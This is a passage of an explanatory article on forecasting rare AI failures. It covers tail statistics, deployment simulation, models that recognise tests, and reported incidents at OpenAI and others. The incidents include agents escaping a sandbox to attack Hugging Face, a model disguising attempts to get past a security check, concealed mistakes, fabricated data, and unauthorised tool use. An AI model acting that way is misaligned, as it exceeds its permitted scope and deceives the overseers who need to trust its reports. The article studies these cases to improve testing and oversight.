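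$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the failure rate were higher than 3/$n$, the test would have had a better than 95 percent chance of showing at least one failure, so 3/$n$ is a 95 percent upper bound.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures still possible in a million similar uses |
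|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passes all 1,000 trials of a test could still fail 3,000 times in a million similar uses. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, so the true number could also be zero.

A short test can easily miss rare misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84 percent chance of finding no falsification. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would do, Apollo found no falsification in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below 0.015 percent with 95 percent confidence.

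That bound holds only for the same task with the same instructions. In AISI's simulated supply-chain evaluation, also reported in the card, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not say whether internet access was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Testing only the stricter wording would have underestimated the rate under the looser wording by a factor of 30, no matter how many trials were run.

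### Measuring how close a query comes to failure

A yes-or-no result doesn't show how likely a request is to draw a harmful answer on the next attempt. A model may refuse two requests even though that chance is 1 in 100 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used it to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

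Measuring such small probabilities by sampling would take billions of attempts. In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one fixed harmful answer for each topic and multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to each successive token in that answer, which takes a single pass through the model. This method understates the danger because it doesn't count answers that give the same information in other words.

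The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Draw $m$ test queries and measure the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with the probability but spreads out the tiny values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share $S$ of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
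4. For a deployment of $n$ queries, set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score, $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$. Converting it back gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries, $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

The straight line is an assumption. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. A straight line fits one of them, the Gumbel shape, and Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that shape here.

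If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In this made-up example, the tester has measured the first two rows and the factor is 2/3:

| Queries | Base-10 logarithm of the highest probability | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
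| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

If the test had sampled only one answer per query, even its riskiest query would almost certainly have produced no failure. Yet the forecast is that a query among the next 100,000 will produce a failure once in 60 attempts.

### The risk of at least one failure

A developer may care less about the single riskiest query than about whether anything goes wrong at all. If each of $n$ queries draws one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is

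$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If 9,990 of 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the other ten each have a probability of 1 in 20, the chance that all the ordinary queries stay harmless is 0.999999 to the power of 9,990, or 99 percent. The chance that all ten risky queries stay harmless is 0.95 to the power of 10, or 60 percent. The aggregate risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.60, or about 41 percent, and nearly all of it comes from 0.1 percent of the queries. A random test of 100 queries has a 90 percent chance of including none of the risky ones, and a tester who assumed that all queries were like the ordinary ones would estimate the risk at 1 percent.

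Small chances of harm can also add up over many uses. Jones and colleagues found high aggregate risks even where no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

Forecasting the aggregate risk involves drawing a probability at random for each future query. Most draws come from the measured values, but those in the top $1/m$ come from the fitted line, which allows for queries riskier than any in the test.

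### How accurate the tail forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. They used small subsets of these queries as tests and larger ones as simulated deployments. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and measured how often a model answering multiple-choice questions chose the worse of two actions, such as one that increased its own power.

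The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| What they forecast | Setting | Tail method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful answer | 100 to 1,000 test queries, 10,000 to 90,000 in use, four Claude models | 1.7 | 2.4 |
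| Share of queries likely to draw one revealing word | 100 to 1,000 test queries | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk of a fixed harmful answer | 1,000 test queries, 10,000 to 500,000 in use | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | Multiple choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | Multiple choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.05 | 4.10 |

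The tail method was better in every row, but some of its errors were large, including one of 1.7, which is a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. If the 1.7 and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these misses may matter little, since the probabilities were mostly tiny and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The multiple-choice questions had only two possible answers, so their highest probabilities were seldom tiny, which makes the error of 0.06 on them less impressive.

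Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error. When forecasting the highest probability of a harmful answer, the simpler method underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases. The tail method leaned towards caution but still underestimated it in 34 percent. A forecast that uses only ten points also depends heavily on which queries were in the test.

A smaller experiment came closer to what users would see. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a revealing word anywhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer for any query were off by 0.17 on average, and were right 75 percent of the time about whether that probability would exceed one half.

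All these experiments drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it, and they leave such shifts to later work. Their deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, so a forecast for billions of queries would extrapolate well beyond the range they checked.

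### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can make test queries resemble real ones by taking them from real use. Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI wrote about such production evaluations in December 2025. A larger study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), compared forecasts with the rates measured after release.

Researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of flagged answers as their forecast. After release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and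 March 2026.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassing content | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
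| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast of a threefold increase in lying about tools was almost exactly right. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, and GPT-5.2's rate would have been a much better prediction.

#### Comparison with simpler forecasts

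On average, the simulation did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, though it did better in 11 of the 20 categories. Across 60 forecasts for three models, Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in any of these models. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

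The simulation was more useful where rates changed. Among categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was a more accurate predictor than the previous rate in 8 of 11, and across all the releases it predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84 percent of the time. But a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, so can't use this result to decide when to trust the simulation over the previous rate.

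OpenAI's usual tests consist of difficult prompts that earlier models handled badly. For disallowed content, where the researchers could compare the two methods, the usual tests predicted the direction of 7 out of 13 large changes and the simulation predicted 12. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content. The models made no errors on it in those tests, so the results could not show which model was worse in use.

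The forecasts were also less of a prediction than the study's title implies. OpenAI registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but they did not significantly beat either comparison. The researchers improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before they looked at the outcomes. These clearly beat the forecasts from the difficult-prompt tests, but the advantage shrank when the researchers corrected an error they found after seeing the results. They no longer count this result as a confirmed prediction.

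#### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the right ones, any remaining gap between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulation. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that they ran the model with different software from the product's, and they have since changed this. If they are right, forecasts for later models should have fewer extreme misses, but only new comparisons with real use can confirm it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published two days after the researchers first saw the GPT-5.4 outcomes, still calls the method experimental and warns of sometimes significant biases.

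The situations that users create also keep changing. While a single model was in use, the typical category varied more from week to week than it did between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Even a perfect forecast for the first week could therefore be wrong a month later, even with the same weights.

A forecast can match the outcome even if both misstate the true amount of misbehaviour, because the same grading model produced both numbers. If that model misses half of all lies, it will miss half both before and after release. The data also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts may not hold in those cases.

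Simulating deployment can miss rare behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. That would help with known dangers but not with those that arise only when users do something new. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

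### Old conversations and simulated tools

Researchers outside the large companies can't replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers held with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They had five recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with rates of misalignment in real use.

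Williams and colleagues directly tested what happens when the test queries differ from those in deployment. Their predictions were off by an average of 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two- or three-year-old conversations like those in WildChat can still give a rough idea of ordinary chatbot misconduct.

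The forecasts were much less accurate for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks, which rarely appear in WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in other categories. That figure is probably not typical, because they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across all kinds of misalignment, most of which belong to this group. It still makes sense that the errors were larger here, since short chats give an agent few chances to go wrong.

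Agents are also harder to test because they act on things outside the conversation. An unreleased model repeating a real programming task could delete files or leak data. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to imitate the replies of the agent's tools. This simulator is given the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time and examples of past tool replies. In a test with GPT-5.5, a judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without the additional information, that figure was 11.6 percent.

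For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to coding agents. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better in such simulations, but the card does not compare these results with rates measured after release. Neither model was flagged at the highest level of severity, though by the 3/$n$ rule such cases could still occur in up to about 55 of every million similar tasks.

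Smaller companies use simulations in a more limited way. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with batches of 100 simulated conversations, each batch taking less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But tools that would change something, such as a customer's account, returned artificial replies, so the tests could not show what would happen in the bank's real systems. Even if a batch of 100 has no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, so such tests are better for finding common faults than for forecasting rare ones.

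### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects to be graded, or more recklessly because it believes nothing real is at stake. In either case, even a very large number of trials gives the wrong rate for its behaviour outside tests.

Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified as tests at least 98.9 percent of the records in every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The low rate for replayed conversations is a strong argument for using them as tests.

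The advantage was smaller for GPT-6 Astra's simulated programming tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

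In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in up to half of the samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had only three days to test. The 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs therefore measure conduct in that test precisely but are a much less certain guide to conduct elsewhere.

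### Models that do not exist yet

All the forecasts so far start from a model that a tester can already run. Before training, a developer has only earlier or smaller models to work from. Once training is under way, the developer can also use unfinished versions of the model.

The GPT-5.2 rates used above for comparison are a forecast of this kind, since OpenAI could have made it without GPT-5.4. Between the two models, the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 of the 20 categories, and the largest change was more than fivefold. GPT-5.2 was thus a fair guide to ordinary misconduct. But a model's rates cannot predict behaviour that first appears in its successor, as calculator hacking did with GPT-5.1.

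A predecessor can also be a very poor guide when training has changed a lot. On one research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 17 of 10,000. A forecast based on the older model's rate would have been about 200 times too high. OpenAI attributes Astra's better conduct to improvements at several stages of training, from pre-training data to grading in reinforcement learning.

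Even versions from the same training run can differ a good deal. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares an early and a late checkpoint from one long reinforcement learning run. Awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent between them. A tester who had examined only the early checkpoint would have underestimated the late checkpoint's awareness tenfold, and would not have known that later safety tests were becoming less trustworthy. The comparison covers one run, so it can't show whether another run would have had the same increase. The loss spikes and unusual weight patterns in the PolyPythias runs show that a run can also deviate from normal training partway through.

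#### One training run per size

Extrapolating from smaller models can also make a forecast seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a developer trains three models, each ten times larger than the last, and they give unsafe answers to 2, 4 and 6 percent of a set of requests. A straight line through these results predicts 8 percent for a model ten times larger again. The three points fit the line perfectly, so the forecast seems very reliable.

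But each point comes from a single training run, and another seed might have given a different value. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs of the same size, and assume that the straight line is correct on average and that $\sigma$ is the same at every size. With $r$ runs at each of the three sizes, the standard error of a forecast for one new model is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{7}{3r}}$$

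The 1 represents chance in the new model's training, and the other term represents chance in the smaller models' training, which tilts or shifts the line. With one run per size, the error is 1.8$\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 2 percentage points, the forecast of 8 percent has a 95 percent range from about 1 to 15 percent.

The developer in this example can't know that. The only evidence about $\sigma$ is how far the points lie from the line, and here that distance is zero. Even when the points do scatter, three points around a fitted line give only one independent measure of the scatter. The 95 percent confidence interval for $\sigma$ then runs from about half to 32 times the estimated value, which is too wide to be useful. With one run per size, the developer also can't tell whether the scatter comes from luck in training or from a bend in the true curve.

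Ten runs at each size would give a usable estimate of $\sigma$ and reduce the forecast error to 1.1$\sigma$, but they would not show whether the trend continues to the larger size. The formula also fails for abilities that only some runs acquire, because the average falls between the two groups of runs. More small models cannot remove the 1 under the square root, which represents the large model's own variation between runs. The developer can eliminate that part of the error only by training the large model and measuring its conduct directly.

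## What developers missed and what they caught around launch

Developers can test a finished model as often as they like and still be surprised after launch. In the best-documented cases, the developer usually had not tested the situation in which the trouble arose, or the model had a flaw that every copy shared. Bad luck in a single run was seldom the main cause. Some of the most serious surprises came before release, during training or testing.

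### Three chatbots in public use

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, mainly as a new way to search the web. In a conversation of about two hours, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In a review of the first week, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repeat itself or reply in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft also admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for general conversation. On 17 February, the company limited each conversation to five questions.

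This was mostly an untested situation. As a conversation gets longer, the model's own earlier replies fill more of its context, so one odd reply can make the next more likely. A test that stops after five questions won't reveal this effect, however often a tester repeats it. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of all conversations, though chance probably affected which long ones turned strange.

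OpenAI had more warning in April 2025, before it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
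| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI trusted the user trial and automated tests over the experts' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

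The trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so adding more users would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI suspects that the flaw came from training, where a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Every user received the same weights, so the flaw was systematic. Another training run might have produced a milder or worse version, but OpenAI does not mention repeating the training with another seed.

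Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong without any new training. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in replies on the social network X. xAI said a few days later that an update to the surrounding software had unintentionally added old instructions to the model's context for about 16 hours. They included instructions not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so an extremist post could get an extremist reply.

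xAI said that the underlying model had not changed, and that it had found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions. That is better evidence than the timing alone. The date and the wording of a system prompt usually have much smaller effects, as the experiments with repeated starts showed. But since xAI had not meant to include these instructions, testing the intended ones could not have predicted how the chatbot would behave.

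### An internal model that kept trying

A model can cause trouble while only its developer's employees have access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that existing tests had not revealed.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of an experiment only to an internal chat service. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour getting around the restrictions meant to stop it. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a security check blocked the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised its next attempt. It stated,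 both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the check.

A persistent model is more likely to get around a restriction because small chances add up over repeated attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a model that stops after five has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while one that makes 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. A restriction that held in every test of a model that stops early may therefore fail against a more persistent one.

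OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, so it trained this model to retain them better. It added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause it, then restored limited access. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, the company had seen no further serious circumvention in the model's internal use. The incidents were a surprise because the old tests suited models that worked for shorter periods and had not covered this situation. But forgetting instructions was also a systematic weakness that would affect many runs.

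Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. It also notes that a replay may not produce the same action, because the model's behavior is partly random and some situations can't be reconstructed exactly.

Suppose that an unwanted action occurs in 30 percent of runs from a given starting point. If a developer replays 20 incidents without changing anything, only about six will recur, and the model will seem to have improved greatly. The share of unwanted actions that the monitor catches is better evidence. OpenAI refers to this share but gives no numbers.

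### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents got out, compromised outside accounts and gained access to Hugging Face's systems, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recounts. METR, which evaluates AI agents, investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would be scored.

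According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

The misconduct involved 700 of the 1,200 agents, too many for it to be a one-in-a-thousand accident. But the agents were in contact, so these were not 700 independent cases. Chance may have determined which agent first found a way out and when, and communication then let others follow. The UK AI Security Institute's agents had influenced one another in the same way, on a much smaller scale. OpenAI was not prepared for the escape or the cooperation, and the agents' conduct did damage in a setting that was supposed to reveal such dangers safely.

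Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI took these steps also because early evidence suggested that its coming Astra model might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. It required a test of Astra's alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions, before employees could use it more widely.

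### Six cases from training and testing

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six more cases, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its new procedure for disclosing them. All six came to light during training or evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* goes through them one by one:

| System or task | Unexpected conduct |
|---|---|
| An unreleased research model that summarised its own unfinished work | Added instructions to disregard its normal constraints |
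| GPT-5.6 Sol, during training | Altered its summaries to hide mistakes |
| A request for earnings figures | Used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures |
| A question about the sizes of lakes | Uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it as a source |
| Several models at work | Used a software repository as a message board |
| A group of agents restricted to local files | Shared files through a public website |

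GPT-5.6 Sol's concealment looks like a systematic flaw. In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour* (2026), Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs an AI security company, finds such conduct unsurprising, because hiding a shortcut serves a model whose objective is a good evaluation. On this account, the same training rewards would push other runs toward concealment, although each run would have to arrive at it by chance before training could reinforce it.

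OpenAI found 27 affected summaries from the unreleased research model, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Without the total number of summaries, that count is little guide to how likely the behaviour is. The rate would be 2.7 percent if the model wrote 1,000 summaries, but about 1 in 37,000 if it wrote a million. OpenAI warns that the six reports don't indicate how often misalignment occurs.

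Some of the conduct may also have gone unnoticed for months. Financial Express reports that OpenAI discovered the lake case on 25 May 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the same case to October 2025, about seven months earlier.

OpenAI's restrictions failed again on 20 September, but this time the company learned of the failure within minutes instead of a week. An agent in training, which should have had no internet access, found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

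### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it would not. Internal tests had found that the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to going beyond what users had authorised, sometimes turning to outside tools without asking even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

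The model had also become less likely to abandon a difficult task halfway, which was an improvement. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. The long-horizon model had posed the same problem, but for GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI tested for it and acted on the results before release.

This case shows that tests can catch a change in a model's average conduct, at least when the change is large and the developer can compare the model with a predecessor. OpenAI gave the press no rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. They also can't check whether users would have seen the same conduct, because the model never reached them, and this makes a problem caught before launch harder to verify than one that was missed.

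It isn't clear whether the training recipe or an unlucky run was to blame. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the cause and to build later versions from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that rewards the right conduct. If the new model behaved well after a change of seed alone, luck would be a plausible explanation, but if the rewards change too, they could also account for the improvement.

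### Why case reports can't give a failure rate

Nobody counts all launches, updates and internal starts, so the rate of surprises is unknown. Surprises are also far more likely to be reported than uneventful launches. Suppose that 10 of 100 launches go badly wrong, and that detailed accounts appear for 80 percent of those but only 2 percent of the others. Readers would see about eight accounts of failures and two of uneventful launches, and might conclude that four in five launches go badly wrong instead of one in ten.

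Incident reports can also leave out failures. Engadget notes that OpenAI kept finding more incidents when it searched its records after the Hugging Face break-in, including more than 50 instances of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites. A developer that never searches its records may report fewer incidents than one that searches carefully, even if its models behave worse. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents only months later.

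OpenAI's framework should make its own reports more regular. Any employee can flag a case, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets as six business days for simple cases and twelve for those that need some investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in would have gone through this slower process, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI doesn't have to publish every unusual output. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, calls the framework a step in the right direction but points out in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* that the process is internal and voluntary.

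The problems developers catch are probably even less visible than the ones they miss. If a developer drops a model before anyone outside has heard of it, the public may never learn that the tests worked. A delay alone is poor evidence that a developer found something dangerous. Anthropic said it had postponed the pre-training of new models by six weeks for reasons unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

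The cause of a single incident is also hard to establish, because developers seldom start the same system many times from the same point. An incident report starts from a run in which the behaviour occurred, and that run alone doesn't show whether the model would do the same thing in 90 percent of restarts or 1 percent. Among these cases, xAI's experiments with Grok's instructions come closest to this kind of repeated testing. Most of the other explanations rest on the developer's own judgement after the event, and developers can easily blame "an untested situation" in hindsight, because the tests will have missed some detail of any incident.

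### Safety cases before further training

On 28 September 2026, the same day it called off GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, which aviation and nuclear power already use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

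According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to do three main things:

1. Avoid rewarding misconduct, by checking training data and penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks. Developers should also track whether a model recognises tests, and set limits beyond which training can't continue.
2. Contain the model, and attack the containment themselves to find gaps.
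3. Monitor the model's actions, keep records that nobody can alter, and pause a run automatically when the monitor detects something serious.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, so they would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol's altered summaries but not to the long-horizon model's conduct when employees used it. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it may be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation, because new levels of ability bring new complexity.

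Combining these measures makes statistical sense. Suppose a training run consists of 10 million independent attempts at tasks, and the developer wants at most a 5 percent chance of a single serious escape. The escape rate must then be below about 1 in 200 million attempts. By the 3/$n$ rule, showing that the rate is that low would take about 600 million test trials with no escapes, 60 times as many as the attempts in the run itself.

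If containment stops 999 of every 1,000 escape attempts, an attempt in 1 of every 200,000 tasks is acceptable, and 600,000 trials without an attempt are enough testing. But this calculation assumes that attempts are independent. The long-horizon model kept trying until it succeeded, and the Hugging Face agents shared information, so one gap could let many agents through. Anyone who multiplies such figures in a safety case has to justify that assumption.

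The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but doubts that fulfilling all of it would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He worries about relying on lists of risks. The GPT-4o update supports this concern, since OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. Attempts are more common than successes, so counting them would help forecasters estimate the rate.

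Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects more fundamentally that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and promises only to minimise incidents. He says a developer should first guarantee that its training won't interfere with other people's systems. No finite number of tests can guarantee this absolutely, but a developer can remove the model's opportunity to interfere. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company says that advanced models should train without live internet access. It also says that it now monitors all internal use with tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. These measures partly meet Heelan's demand and cover the later stages that the September guidelines left out.

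On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry should adopt such requirements. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient each time a model is about to cross an agreed threshold of ability, and the first threshold would focus on whether they can reliably monitor the model (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If $L$ is the average loss per token, then

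$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

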